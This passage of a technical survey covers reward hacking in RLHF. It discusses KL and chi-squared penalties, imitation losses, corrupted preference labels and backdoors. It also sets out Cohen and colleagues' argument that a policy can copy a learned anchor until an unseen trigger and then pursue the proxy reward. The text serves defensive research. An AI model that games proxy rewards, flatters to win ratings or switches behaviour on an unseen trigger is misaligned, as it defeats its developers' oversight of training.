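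Carey (2019), in *How Useful Is Quantilization for Mitigating Specification-Gaming?*, worked out which reward errors the guarantee covers. If the proxy never understates the true reward, and overstates it by L on average on the reference policy's outputs, then the quantilizer's true reward is at least its proxy reward minus L/q. No other policy limited to outputs the reference policy can produce has a better worst case for the same cap. If a policy sometimes produces an output the reference policy never would, there is no limit to how far its true reward can fall below its proxy reward.

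If the proxy can also understate the true reward by any amount, the quantilizer loses its guarantee. Some reference answers might be far better than their scores and others far worse, with the errors offsetting on average. Selecting by score could then keep the terrible answers and drop the excellent ones. Only copying the reference policy exactly still has a guaranteed worst case.

Carey tested quantilizers on three simulated tasks with deliberately flawed proxies, using human demonstrations as the reference. The tasks were driving a car up a hill, controlling a hopping robot, and playing a pinball game in which a player can score endlessly by trapping the ball between two bumpers. Ordinary reinforcement learning exploited the flaw in all three, and the quantilizers beat it each time. But only the quantilizer with q = 0.01 on the hopping robot did substantially better than plain imitation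 of all the demonstrations. The quantilizers did somewhat worse than imitation on the car and pinball tasks, and pinball was the only task to which the guarantee applied. One likely problem is the shortage of examples, since the top 1% of 380 pinball games is about four games.

### Penalizing the states that a policy reaches

Laidlaw and colleagues, whose definition of reward hacking required a proxy to correlate with the true reward under a base policy, used that correlation to derive a different penalty. It relies on the χ² (chi-squared) divergence:

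$$\chi^2(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_x\frac{(P(x)-Q(x))^2}{Q(x)}$$

Let r be the correlation under the reference policy, let σ_R and σ_proxy be the standard deviations of the two rewards there, and write Δ for the change in an average between the reference policy and the trained one. Their theorem is

$$\frac{\Delta_{\text{true}}}{\sigma_R}\ \ge\ \frac1r\left(\frac{\Delta_{\text{proxy}}}{\sigma_{\text{proxy}}}-\sqrt{(1-r^2)\,\chi^2}\right)$$

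The proof of this starts by rescaling both rewards to have mean 0 and standard deviation 1 under the reference policy. The proxy is then r times the true reward plus √(1 − r²) times an error with standard deviation 1 that is uncorrelated with the true reward. By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, moving to another policy can raise the average error by at most √χ². Any gain in the proxy beyond √(1 − r²) times √χ² must therefore come from the true reward.

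This suggests maximizing the proxy reward minus λ√χ², with λ = σ_proxy√(1 − r²). Suppose the exploit that scores 1,000 has a true reward of 0, and the proxy is exactly right about ordinary answers, whose rewards have a mean of 0 and a variance of 1. The exploit adds 1,000² × 10⁻⁶ = 1 to the variance of the proxy, so σ_proxy is √2, r is 1/√2, and λ is 1. If a policy uses the exploit in 1% of answers, √χ² is about 10, so the penalty cancels the gain of 10 in proxy reward. The penalty and the gain both grow in proportion to the rate of use, so they cancel at any other rate too.

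But the company has to know r to set λ this way. A sample of 100,000 reference answers has only about a 10% chance of containing the exploit. If the exploit is missing, the proxy looks perfect, r appears to be 1, and the formula gives a penalty of zero. The company's 100 checked answers are far less likely to contain the exploit.

Laidlaw and colleagues also changed the penalty to compare the policies' occupancy, which is how often each policy reaches each state, or each combination of state and action. RLHF compares the probabilities of actions, but in a task with many steps, small changes in action can add up to a very different outcome. In a simulator of diabetes patients, a policy that gave slightly less insulin each time stayed close to the reference policy's actions while patients' glucose levels moved far outside the healthy range. The researchers estimated differences in occupancy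 with a second network trained to tell the two policies' behaviour apart. For a chatbot that gives a single answer, the two kinds of penalty are the same.

The comparison of penalties covered five environments: the traffic and insulin simulators, a pandemic simulator whose proxy left out the political cost of lockdowns, a chatbot whose true reward was the score of a larger reward model, and a small grid in which a robot could stand in a sprinkler and make all the tomatoes look watered. The table gives the median true reward over five runs (higher is better). For occupancy penalties, it shows the better of the two versions.

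| Environment | Reference policy | No penalty | KL on actions | KL on occupancy | χ² on occupancy | Trained on true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Traffic (thousands) | −2.28 | −57.38 | −1.33 | −1.25 | −1.15 | −0.93 |
| Pandemic | −12.26 | −29.57 | −12.20 | −10.24 | −10.68 | −2.65 |
| Insulin (thousands) | −72.6 | −599.0 | −73.4 | −48.9 | −47.6 | −43.4 |
| Chatbot | 16.37 | 9.16 | 16.81 | 16.81 | 16.94 | not tested |
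| Tomatoes | 5.86 | 2.35 | 6.33 | 7.07 | 9.17 | 8.54 |

Training without a penalty was worse than the reference policy in every case. Penalizing occupancy instead of actions made a large difference for insulin and tomatoes. χ² generally did as well as KL or better, except in the pandemic simulator, and the difference between them was small for the chatbot. These results use the penalty strength that gave the highest true reward in each case. A company could only approximate that choice by having its experts check answers from several trained policies.

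### How much of the protection comes from the KL penalty

The company might do better to work on its reward model, if an accurate one could make the penalty unnecessary. In *Learning a Pessimistic Reward Model in RLHF*, Xu, Kang and colleagues (2025) trained a reward model to be cautious. They repeatedly used it to select the best of 64 answers, then adjusted it to score the selected answers lower relative to answers from a reference policy, while still training it to predict the human choices in its data. As a result, answers lose high scores that the data do not support.

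They tested this on summaries of Reddit posts with a one-billion-parameter language model. The table shows how often another model rated the trained policy's summary above a human-written one, with the KL divergence from the reference policy in brackets.

| Reward model | With KL penalty | Without KL penalty |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 40.2% (9.2 nats) | 7.2% (192.6 nats) |
| Pessimistic | 36.0% (11.6 nats) | 40.8% (114.0 nats) |

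Removing the penalty was disastrous with the ordinary reward model but helped with the pessimistic one, whose best policy was far from the reference. Distance from the reference policy is therefore not harmful in itself. But the pessimistic model's best result was only 0.6 points above the ordinary model's, so on this task pessimism was more a substitute for the penalty than an improvement on it. On a second task, writing positive film reviews, Xu and colleagues' method reached 98.3% positive sentiment, against 91.8% for ordinary training with a KL penalty. A pessimistic model still has to fit the ratings, so it would also learn any consistent bias in them.

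In another approach, called reference resets, the developer keeps the penalty but periodically replaces the reference policy with the current one. In theory this should weaken the protection, because each round multiplies the probabilities by another factor of exp(R/β). After i rounds, the optimum is the same as after a single round with a penalty of β/i. With β = 0.2, the share of answers using the exploit that scores 1 would rise from 0.015% after one round to 2.2% after two and 99.8% after four.

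Ackermann, Noukhovitch and colleagues (2026), in *Gradient Regularization Mitigates Reward Hacking in Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, found that resets nevertheless improved results on the same kind of summaries. Judged by a larger reward model, Pythia 1B's summaries beat the reference summaries 78.1% of the time with resets and 62.2% with a fixed reference policy. Resets also helped two other models and made no real difference for a fourth. No fixed value of β did as well for Pythia 1B, so the resets did more than weaken the penalty.

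Their explanation is that an exploit is often a sharp peak in the proxy reward. If true quality changes gradually between similar answers, then when two nearly identical answers get very different scores, at least one of the scores must be wrong. Training for a long time between resets seems to move the policy towards flatter regions, where small changes to the policy hardly affect its reward. In each period, the reward model's error on the policy's current answers fell as the gradient became smaller.

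Ackermann and colleagues then encouraged flatness directly by subtracting a multiple of the squared length of the gradient from the objective, and used no KL penalty. They trained two small models on school mathematics, with rewards from either a rule that checks the final answer or a language model acting as judge. The table shows the percentage of test problems solved.

| Regularization | Rule, 0.5B model | Rule, 1.5B model | Judge, 0.5B model | Judge, 1.5B model |
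|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 3.0 | 37.5 | 3.0 | 37.5 |
| None | 52.1 | 72.9 | 20.7 | 1.9 |
| KL penalty | 44.2 | 72.4 | 24.2 | 55.5 |
| Gradient penalty | 56.2 | 75.7 | 41.0 | 67.8 |

The KL penalty hindered training or made little difference when the reward came from a reliable rule. It mattered most for the larger model trained with the judge, where training without regularization destroyed nearly all of the model's ability. Models trained without it learned to fool the judge with extra brackets and invented formatting tags. The developers of GLM-4.5 and Olmo dropped the KL penalty for tasks with rule-based rewards, while the Kimi team kept it for stability.

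The gradient penalty did better than the KL penalty in all four columns, but the tests used models of at most three billion parameters. Ackermann and colleagues also warn that the gradient penalty could lead a policy towards reward errors that are flat instead of sharp. A consistent preference for flattery may be such an error, since many similar flattering answers would score too highly.

### When the reference policy is safe but poor

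A penalty for departing from the reference policy suppresses a brilliant answer as much as an exploit if the reference policy gives each once in a million times and the reward model scores them the same. A weak reference policy therefore limits what training can achieve, even if that policy is entirely safe. In the pandemic simulator, the best penalty raised true reward from −12.26 to −10.24, while training on the true reward reached −2.65.

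Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, used the reference policy for comparison instead. Their method trains a policy on the proxy reward, shows people examples of its behaviour next to the reference policy's, and asks which they prefer. Each comparison gives information about the behaviour that the faulty reward encourages. The method then learns a correction to the proxy and trains again. It keeps the correction small where the proxy already agrees with people's choices, and where the proxy disagrees, it mainly lowers the reward of the behaviour people rejected.

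Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues tested this in the traffic, pandemic, insulin and tomato environments. The reference policies came from small sets of driving or medical demonstrations, real pandemic measures, and a robot trained to water only some of the tomatoes. Optimizing the repaired rewards produced better policies than optimizing the original proxy with a penalty for departing from the reference policy. They attribute this to reference policies that were too weak for any of the penalties to work well. Their method still matched or beat the alternatives when the reference policy was random, in which case no penalty for departing from it could give useful guidance.

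The researchers simulated the preferences from the true reward, so they had some random noise but no consistent bias. A company would have to pay for new, trustworthy comparisons in every round. Repair also did not remove every exploit. In the insulin simulator, longer training on the repaired reward eventually made the policy worse again.

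## Imitating demonstrations while optimizing a reward

A reference policy has to come from somewhere, and the company's 100 checked answers are an obvious source. Each is a demonstration, consisting of a prompt x_j and a good answer y_j. One way to use them is to add an imitation loss to the objective, so that training maximizes

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]+\lambda\,\frac1k\sum_{j=1}^{k}\ln\pi(y_j\mid x_j)$$

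where λ is the weight on imitation. The other is to learn a policy π_BC from the demonstrations by behaviour cloning, and then penalize the trained policy for departing from this clone:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi}[R(x,y)]-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})$$

The imitation loss and the penalty differ most on prompts without a demonstration. The imitation loss has no term for these prompts, so it can help there only if learning the 100 answers also changes how the model answers other questions. The penalty applies to every prompt, but on an unfamiliar one it pulls the policy towards the clone's prediction of what an expert would do, which may be wrong.

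They also use KL divergence in opposite orders. If the demonstrations come from an expert policy π_E, minimizing the average of −ln π(y) is the same as minimizing KL(π_E‖π), because the two differ by a constant. This divergence is large when the policy rarely gives the expert's answers, whereas KL(π‖π_BC) is large when the policy often gives answers that the clone rarely gives.

In a simple case, a prompt has one demonstrated answer and an exploit that scores G more than that answer. If the policy uses the exploit in a share s of its answers and the demonstrated answer in the rest, the objective is sG + λ ln(1 − s), up to a constant. The best share is s = 1 − λ/G when the weight λ is below G, and zero otherwise. With G = 1, a weight of 0.5 leaves the exploit in half of the answers, and a weight of 1 removes it. With G = 1,000, removing it takes a weight of 1,000. The exploit's probability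 before training does not affect the best share, though it would with a KL penalty.

Which order of the KL penalty works better probably depends on the task. *Future-KL Regularized GRPO* (2026), one of the few direct comparisons, trained a small model on mathematics and got better results from KL(π‖π_ref), probably because the other order kept the model's answers too varied. However, its penalties used a reference policy instead of expert answers. For image and video models, the survey *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) lists DDRL, a method that counters reward hacking by penalizing KL(data‖π), the order that an imitation loss uses. Imitation can also weaken a model's other skills. Lambert explains that fitting new examples this way can lower the probability of the model's earlier behavior, whereas reinforcement learning can often preserve it.

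### Demonstrations make honest rewards faster to learn from

The clearest theory of the cloned policy comes from Tiapkin and colleagues (2023), in *Demonstration-Regularized RL*. In a task with a limited number of states and A possible actions in each, they clone the expert by counting:

$$\pi_{\mathrm{BC}}(a\mid s)=\frac{N(s,a)+1}{N(s)+A}$$

Here N(s) is the number of times the demonstrations visit state s, and N(s,a) is the number of times the expert takes action a there. The formula adds one to each count N(s,a), so no action gets a probability of zero.

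Suppose the company's assistant handles ten kinds of question and has five possible replies to each. The experts demonstrate each kind ten times and always choose the same reply. The clone then gives that reply 11/15 of the time, or 73%, and each of the others 6.7% of the time. If a kind of question had no demonstrations, the clone would give each reply 20% of the time. A cloned language model would instead fall back on behavior from its earlier training, which may or may not be good.

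In this example, KL(expert‖clone) is ln(15/11), or 0.31 nats. With 1,000 demonstrations, 100 of each kind, it would be ln(105/101), or 0.039 nats. Ten times as many demonstrations reduce the divergence by a factor of about eight here, and the factor approaches ten as the initial number of demonstrations grows.

Tiapkin and colleagues prove that this 1/N rate holds in general. For N demonstrations of a task with S states and H steps, with probability at least 1 − δ,

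$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})\le\frac{6SAH\,\ln(2e^4N)\,\ln(12HN^2/\delta)+18AH}{N}$$

The divergence is summed over all steps and averaged over the expert's behaviour. No method can achieve a better rate, apart from logarithmic factors. But the constants are far too large for the bound to be useful with a small trusted set. For the company's 100 demonstrations and δ = 0.05, the bound is about 411 nats, while choosing replies at random would give a divergence of only 1.61 nats.

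The next step explains how cloning helps reinforcement learning. Let V(π) be a policy's average reward, and suppose training finds a policy whose penalized reward is within ε of the best possible. The expert is one of the policies that training could have found, so

$$V(\pi)\ \ge\ V(\pi)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})\ \ge\ V(\pi_E)-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_E\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{BC}})-\varepsilon$$

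The trained policy can therefore fall short of the expert by at most ε plus β times KL(expert‖clone). Because that divergence falls as 1/N, the developer can raise β in proportion to N without increasing the shortfall. A stronger penalty makes the search easier, and the number of trial runs that their algorithm needs falls as 1/(βε). Putting these together, the number of trial runs is of order

$$\frac{H^6S^3A^2}{N\varepsilon^2}$$

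up to logarithms, so twice as many demonstrations halve the amount of reinforcement learning. This assumes that the expert is within ε/2 of the best possible policy and that the learner observes the true reward.

The same rate provably holds when the learner has to estimate the reward from people's preferences. People compare pairs of outputs from the clone, the learner fits a reward to their choices, and training maximizes that reward with the same penalty. People may make random mistakes, but their chance of preferring one output to the other must depend only on the difference in true reward and rise with it. The number of comparisons and the number of demonstrations must each be at least of order 1/ε.

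That many demonstrations may be enough without any reward. Tiapkin and colleagues point out that if the expert is optimal, or always acts the same way in the same state, imitation alone can come about as close to the best policy as training with a reward. Reward training helps when the expert is imperfect and varies its actions in the same state. Imitation alone is then guaranteed to come only within order √ε of the best policy, instead of order ε. If ε is 0.01, that is a gap of about 0.1 instead of 0.01, ignoring constants.

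The theorem concerns learning speed and does not address corrupted rewards. If we replace the true reward with a proxy, the chain of inequalities still holds, but it guarantees only that the trained policy's proxy reward is nearly as high as the expert's. A policy that exploits the proxy can easily meet that condition. If the proxy's average is wrong by at most e for both policies, the trained policy's true reward can fall short of the expert's by up to an additional 2e, and more demonstrations do not reduce this term. A small KL(expert‖clone) also does not ensure that the clone rarely does harmful things.

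### An imitation loss from a worst-case reward

Imitation also appears in a method designed to be cautious about the reward. Many reward functions can fit the same preference data, so Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, look for the policy that does best under the least favourable of them.

The data consist of prompts with a preferred answer y_w and a rejected answer y_l. The standard model of such choices, named after Bradley and Terry, gives y_w a probability of σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) of winning, where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)). Let L(r) be the average of −ln σ(r(y_w) − r(y_l)) over the data, which is small when r fits the choices well. Liu and colleagues solve

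$$\max_\pi\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(y)-r(y')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+L(r)\Big\}$$

where y comes from the policy π and y' from a fixed baseline policy π_base. The minimization looks for a reward that makes π look poor compared with the baseline, but a reward that contradicts the data pays for it through L(r). The baseline is necessary because comparisons reveal only differences, so adding ten points to every answer's reward would fit just as well.

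The objective looks hard to optimize, but it simplifies in four steps.

1. Under certain conditions on the set of possible rewards, the maximum and minimum can change places. It is enough, for example, that the rewards are linear functions of fixed features with bounded coefficients.
2. For a given r, the best policy is now the KL-penalized optimum π_r from the previous section, and its penalized reward is β ln Z_r. This leaves

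$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\beta\ln Z_r-r(y')\big]+L(r)\Big\}$$

3. The formula for that optimum also gives r(y') = β ln(π_r(y')/π_ref(y')) + β ln Z_r. Substituting this cancels β ln Z_r and leaves −β ln π_r(y'), plus a term that does not depend on r.
4. Each reward corresponds to a policy, so we can search over policies directly:

$$\min_\pi\Big\{\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[-\ln\pi(y')\big]+L_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\pi)\Big\}$$

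The first term is an imitation loss on the baseline's answers. The second is the direct preference optimization (DPO) loss, which is L(r) with β ln(π(y)/π_ref(y)) in place of the reward r(y).

Liu and colleagues illustrate the effect of the extra term with three answers, a, b and c, whose true rewards are 1, 0.5 and 0. The reference policy gives them probabilities of 0.45, 0.45 and 0.1, and the data contain a single comparison, in which a beat b. The DPO loss is then ln(1 + (π(b)/π(a))^β). It is lowest whenever π(b) is zero and π(a) is not, so a policy can minimize the loss while giving c, the worst answer, half the time. Adding −ln π(a) to the loss makes the policy choose a every time.

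In the experiments, the imitated answers were the preferred answers in the preference data. For the company, these would come from the untrusted set. If a user had wrongly preferred b, the extra term would have made the policy choose b every time. The theory allows other baselines as long as the preference data cover their answers well, so the company could imitate its 100 checked answers instead.

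The table compares DPO with and without the imitation loss for two models with about seven billion parameters each. MT-Bench scores run from 1 to 10, and AlpacaEval 2.0 gives the length-adjusted percentage of answers that a version of GPT-4 preferred to its own.

| Model and test | Reference policy | DPO | DPO with imitation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-based, MT-Bench | 5.09 | 7.28 | 7.38 |
| Mistral-based, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 7.2 | 21.2 | 23.3 |
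| Gemma-based, MT-Bench | 7.27 | 7.69 | 7.92 |
| Gemma-based, AlpacaEval 2.0 | 8.4 | 15.4 | 15.5 |

The gains are consistent but small. In direct comparisons on prompts like those in training, GPT-4 preferred the version with imitation 56% of the time for the Mistral-based model and 54% for the other. With 150 comparisons each, either result could be due to chance. The effect on training was clearer. Under plain DPO, the preferred answers in the data became steadily less probable, and adding the imitation loss greatly reduced this decline.

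Nobody corrupted the preferences in these experiments, and the theory assumes that the true reward generated them. Under that assumption, the shortfall in true reward is guaranteed to shrink as 1/√n as the number of comparisons n grows. The guarantee relies on setting both η and β in proportion to 1/√n, so the weight on imitation, ηβ, falls as 1/n. That makes sense when the danger is too little data, because more comparisons leave fewer rewards that fit. But if most users prefer flattery, more comparisons rule out the true reward, and even the least favourable reward that fits them will favour flattery, so the company would need a larger imitation weight.

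### How much weight imitation needs

We can calculate the weight in a simple case. Suppose a single number in the model controls flattery, so the assistant gives an accurate answer with the same probability t on every prompt and a flattering one otherwise. The reference policy gives each half the time. Every comparison in the untrusted set is between an accurate and a flattering answer, and a share f of them favours flattery. With unlimited data, DPO alone leads to

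$$\frac{t}{1-t}=\left(\frac{1-f}{f}\right)^{1/\beta}$$

At β = 0.1 the exponent is 10, so DPO turns a modest majority among users into near certainty. Now add −λ ln t, the imitation loss on trusted answers that are all accurate. Setting the derivative of the total loss to zero gives the weight that produces a given t:

$$\lambda=\frac{\beta}{1-t}\left[\sigma\!\left(\beta\ln\frac{t}{1-t}\right)-(1-f)\right]$$

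For t = 0.9 and β = 0.1, this is f − 0.445. A negative result means that more than 90% of DPO's answers are already accurate without help. The table also shows the effect of imitating the users' preferred answers instead. As the company puts more weight on those answers, the assistant copies the users' choices, and t approaches 1 − f.

| Comparisons that favour flattery | Accurate answers with DPO alone | Accurate answers when strongly imitating users' choices | Weight on trusted answers needed for 90% accurate |
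|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | over 99.99% | 80% | 0 |
| 40% | 98.3% | 60% | 0 |
| 50% | 50% | 50% | 0.05 |
| 60% | 1.7% | 40% | 0.15 |
| 80% | under 0.01% | 20% | 0.35 |

The trusted answers are unnecessary until nearly half of the comparisons are wrong. Beyond that point, the weight they need rises with the share of wrong comparisons. Imitating the users' choices instead makes the assistant less accurate than DPO alone when most of those choices are right, and cannot bring it to 90% accuracy at any weight when most are wrong.

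The number of trusted answers does not appear in the formula because a single number controls the model's behaviour on every prompt. A real language model, however, can memorize 100 trusted answers. The imitation loss on them then falls almost to zero and no longer changes the model's behaviour, while the model may still flatter users on every other prompt. A backdoor could also survive at any weight on the imitation loss, because the trusted prompts don't contain its trigger.

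### Experiments with corrupted preferences

Random errors do more damage in practice than this calculation suggests, because real data are limited and models can memorize mistakes. *TUR-DPO* (2026) flipped preference labels at random and measured win rates on school mathematics problems. The win rate of plain DPO, which has no imitation loss, fell from 58.7% on clean data to 56.2% with 10% of labels flipped, 47.6% with 20% and 42.1% with 30%. A version that gives less weight to uncertain pairs fell from 62.8% to 51.3%.

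In *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026), the method that held up best with up to 40% of labels flipped relied on a separate reward model that was not trained on the flipped labels. Although this is not an imitation loss, it supports the table's conclusion that the signal that counteracts corrupted feedback has to come from a source the corruption has not reached.

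The imitation losses in recent work on preferences mostly lack such a source. *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-based Preference Optimization* (2026) added imitation of the preferred answers to DPO and tried weights from 0.01 to 0.5, of which 0.03 worked best. At 0.5, the imitation loss was about as large as the preference loss at the start of training, which the paper gives as the upper limit for a supporting term. The preferences were not deliberately corrupted, and none of these experiments varied the imitation weight and the corruption rate together. A company that tuned the weight on ordinary data would probably choose a low one, which the calculation suggests could be too low under a strong bias.

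In *Small-Margin Preferences Still Matter*, Pang, Zhu and colleagues (2026) use imitation more selectively. They sort pairs by how clearly one answer beats the other, train on the clear pairs first, and apply a preference loss only to those. On ambiguous pairs, which could destabilize preference training, the model imitates the preferred answer instead. Imitating the wrong answer does little harm if both are good, but if a planted pair has a bad preferred answer, imitation would teach that answer directly.

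*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) studies deliberate flips of preference labels. It considers policies whose log-probabilities depend linearly on fixed features of each answer, apart from a normalizing constant. For these policies, flipping a pair's label changes its gradient by β times the difference between the two answers' features, whatever the current parameters are. A defender can therefore calculate before training starts how much damage each flip could do. The main defence removes the K pairs whose flips could do the most damage, where K is an upper limit on the number of flips. A softer version gives those pairs less weight. Neither defence needs trusted labels.

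They prove that the parameters end up within Δ/μ of those that clean data would have given. Δ bounds how much the surviving flips and the removal of good pairs change the gradient, and μ measures how sharply the loss curves. Penalizing the squared distance from the reference parameters increases the curvature, which limits both the attack and what the model can learn from clean data. An imitation loss on trusted answers has the same trade-off, but in this kind of model it adds curvature only in directions that affect the answers to the trusted prompts, so an attacker can still push the parameters in other directions.

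### Experiments with faulty rewards

Robotics researchers have combined rewards with imitation for longer. A common method, TD3+BC, which the textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) presents as a simple and strong baseline, chooses actions to maximize

$$c\,Q(s,\pi(s))-(\pi(s)-a)^2$$

where a is the demonstrated action, Q estimates the total future reward, and c sets the balance between them. If the action is a single number, the best choice departs from the demonstration by c/2 times the slope of Q at the chosen action. In *TROFI* (2025), c is inversely proportional to the average size of Q, so multiplying every reward by 1,000 would make no difference. But this doesn't stop Q from being steep in the wrong direction.

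*TROFI* tested the method on expert demonstrations of a simulated hopping robot, where a score of about 100 is expert level. Imitation alone scored 111.5, and imitation with the true reward scored 110.2. The demonstrations were so good that a reward could hardly have improved on them. But with apparently random rewards, the score fell to 14.1, even though the policy was still trained to imitate the experts.

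The right balance also depends on the reward. *Minimal Ingredients for Reward Assignment from Expert Demonstrations* (2025) tuned the strength of imitation separately for each reward function, and found that TD3+BC performed badly without this tuning on rewards learned from demonstrations. Tuning requires a trustworthy measure of performance, so the company would have to keep some of its checked answers out of training, which leaves fewer to imitate.

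Supervised training beforehand does not replace a strong anchor during reward training. *Verifier Errors in RLVR* (2026) trained models on supervised examples and then with GRPO, a reinforcement learning method that compares several answers to the same prompt, using a faulty automatic checker to reward answers. The share of answers the checker accepted rose from 69.5% to 99.4%, while the share that were correct fell from 30.5% to 2.2%. Reward training had a poor starting point, because 56.2% of the accepted answers were already wrong after supervised training. With a different mixture of supervised examples, the share of correct answers fell from 31.2% to 0.5%.

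### Aiming for the demonstrations' score

Demonstrations can also change what the reward asks for. Rita, Strub and colleagues (2024), in *Countering Reward Over-optimization in LLM with Demonstration-Guided Reinforcement Learning*, train the model to match the score of a demonstrated answer y_d instead of maximizing the score:

$$R'(x,y)=-\big(R(x,y)-R(x,y_d)\big)^2$$

If the expert's answer scores 8, an exploit that scores 1,000 now gets −984,064, so the model has no reason to use it.

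They tested this by rewarding text to which a fixed language model assigned high probability. Ordinary reinforcement learning produced repetitive, unnatural sentences that scored higher than human writing. The new objective brought the average score within 1% of the human average and raised a naturalness rating from 0.20 before training to 0.32. In a task of writing positive film reviews, a carefully tuned KL penalty could also match the scores of human reviews, but small changes in its weight, β, changed the model's behaviour drastically.

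This method needs a demonstration for every training prompt, and the summarization experiment used about 22,000. It still relies on the reward model to distinguish good answers from bad ones. If the reward model lowers the score of an expert's answer to 5 for not flattering the user, a poor answer with enough flattery to score 5 gets the same reward.

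## When the reference policy is itself learned from demonstrations

The company trusts its experts, but it can't calculate how likely an expert would be to give a particular answer, so it has to penalize departures from a model trained to imitate them. Cohen, Bengio and colleagues (2024) argue in *RL, but Don't Do Anything I Wouldn't Do* that using this model in place of the experts can remove much of the protection, and that more demonstrations restore it only very slowly.

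The problem starts with the order of the two policies in the KL divergence. Cloning makes KL(π_E‖π_BC) small, where π_E is the experts' policy and π_BC the clone, and the penalty keeps KL(π‖π_BC) small for the trained policy π. Safety requires a small KL(π‖π_E), so that the trained policy rarely does what the experts would not. Keeping the first two divergences small does not guarantee that the third is small, because KL divergence does not obey the triangle inequality, the rule that the distance between two points is never more than the sum of their distances to a third point.

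Cohen and colleagues prove this with only two outcomes. Suppose an answer is either safe or harmful. The experts never give the harmful answer, the clone gives it 1% of the time, and the trained policy is identical to the clone. Then

- KL(π_E‖π_BC) = ln(1/0.99) ≈ 0.01 nats
- KL(π‖π_BC) = 0
- KL(π‖π_E) = ∞

If a better clone gave the harmful answer one time in a million, the first divergence would be a millionth of a nat, but the third would still be infinite. Reward training can also amplify the clone's mistake. A policy that always gives the harmful answer is only ln 100, or 4.6 nats, from the clone that gives it 1% of the time.

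### The anchor is weakest where demonstrations are missing

The counting formula from *Demonstration-Regularized RL* shows where such mistakes are largest. Suppose each kind of question has ten possible replies, and the experts always choose the same one. If they have demonstrated a kind of question 100 times, the clone gives each of the other nine replies probability 1/110. A policy that always uses one of those nine has a divergence from the clone of ln 110, or 4.7 nats. If they have never demonstrated it, the clone gives every reply probability 1/10, and the divergence is only ln 10, or 2.3 nats.

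The last column of the table assumes that the reward model scores one bad reply at 1 and all others at 0, and that the company trains with β = 0.25.

| Demonstrations of this kind of question | Clone's probability for the bad reply | Divergence if the policy always gives it | Share of answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | 2.3 nats | 86% |
| 100 | 0.9% | 4.7 nats | 33% |
| 10,000 | 0.01% | 9.2 nats | 0.5% |

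More demonstrations of familiar questions don't help with the first row. The 1/N bound on cloning error doesn't reflect this weakness because it averages over the situations that experts encounter and gives no weight to those they never encounter. But the trained policy may encounter those situations often, especially in a task with many steps, where its actions affect what happens next.

The clone has no evidence about how the experts would reply, so it reasonably spreads probability over all ten replies, as a good predictor would. But a good anchor should allow fewer replies when it lacks evidence.

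### A theorem about unfamiliar situations

A language model generalizes from one question to another, so it does better than a table of counts. Cohen and colleagues therefore study a Bayesian imitator, which generalizes as well as theory permits. It starts with many models of the demonstrator and gives each a prior weight. After every demonstrated action, it multiplies each model's weight by the probability the model gave to that action. Its prediction is the weighted average of the models' predictions.

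In Solomonoff induction, which Ray Solomonoff proposed in 1964, the models are all the computer programs that make predictions, and a program of ℓ bits has a prior weight of 2^(−ℓ). Ten extra bits reduce a program's prior weight by a factor of about a thousand. The Kolmogorov complexity K(x) is the length in bits of the shortest program that specifies x.

Let ξ be this imitator, U the total proxy reward on a scale from 0 to 1, and h the history so far. Suppose an event E has just happened for the first time. For any target v below the highest expected reward attainable, there is a policy π whose expected reward exceeds v and for which

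$$\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\xi)\le\Delta\ln 2,\qquad \Delta=K(U)+K(E)+K\big(v\,\xi(h)\big)+d$$

The constant d covers a short piece of search code, and v ξ(h) is a number used to determine when the search stops. (The printed theorem has a looser constant, but the proof gives this one.) The divergence covers all of the policy's remaining actions. If Δ were 100 bits, the bound would be 69 nats in total, or 0.00007 nats per token over a million tokens. The bound contains no term for the number of demonstrations or for how well the experts behaved.

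The proof has four steps.

1. Let π\* be a program that searches for a policy with an expected reward above v and then follows it.
2. For every model ν, construct a second model ν′ that predicts exactly as ν does until E happens, and afterwards predicts that the demonstrator will act like π\*. This takes at most Δ extra bits, so the prior weight of ν′ is at least 2^(−Δ) times that of ν.
3. Because E has never happened before, ν and ν′ have given the same probability to every demonstration. The data therefore leave the ratio of their weights unchanged.
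4. Added up over all ν, the altered models hold at least 2^(−Δ) of the total weight. The imitator thus gives any sequence of actions at least 2^(−Δ) times the probability that π\* gives it. The KL divergence is an average of the logarithm of this ratio, so it is at most Δ ln 2.

Suppose none of the company's demonstrations answers a question in Icelandic. The demonstrations then fit two hypotheses equally well: the experts always answer honestly, or they answer honestly until the first question in Icelandic and then do whatever earns the most thumbs-up. The second hypothesis is longer and so less probable, but a careful Bayesian imitator can't rule it out. A policy can copy the imitator until such a question arrives, using none of its KL allowance, and then use all of it to switch to seeking thumbs-up.

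This failure can occur even though U never exceeds 1, whereas the exploits with heavy-tailed rewards require enormous scores. The argument also assumes that a policy with nearly the highest possible reward is dangerous. Cohen and colleagues take this assumption from earlier arguments that a very capable agent could best secure its reward by taking control of whatever produces it. If the proxy had no such exploit, the behavior the theorem describes would be harmless.

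Cohen and colleagues considered replacing KL divergence with total variation distance, which depends on differences between probabilities instead of ratios, and found it worse. When that distance is limited, only reward-maximizing actions become more probable, even if the reference policy is a perfect copy of the experts. A finite KL divergence at least rules out actions that have zero probability under the reference policy.

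### Why more data helps so slowly

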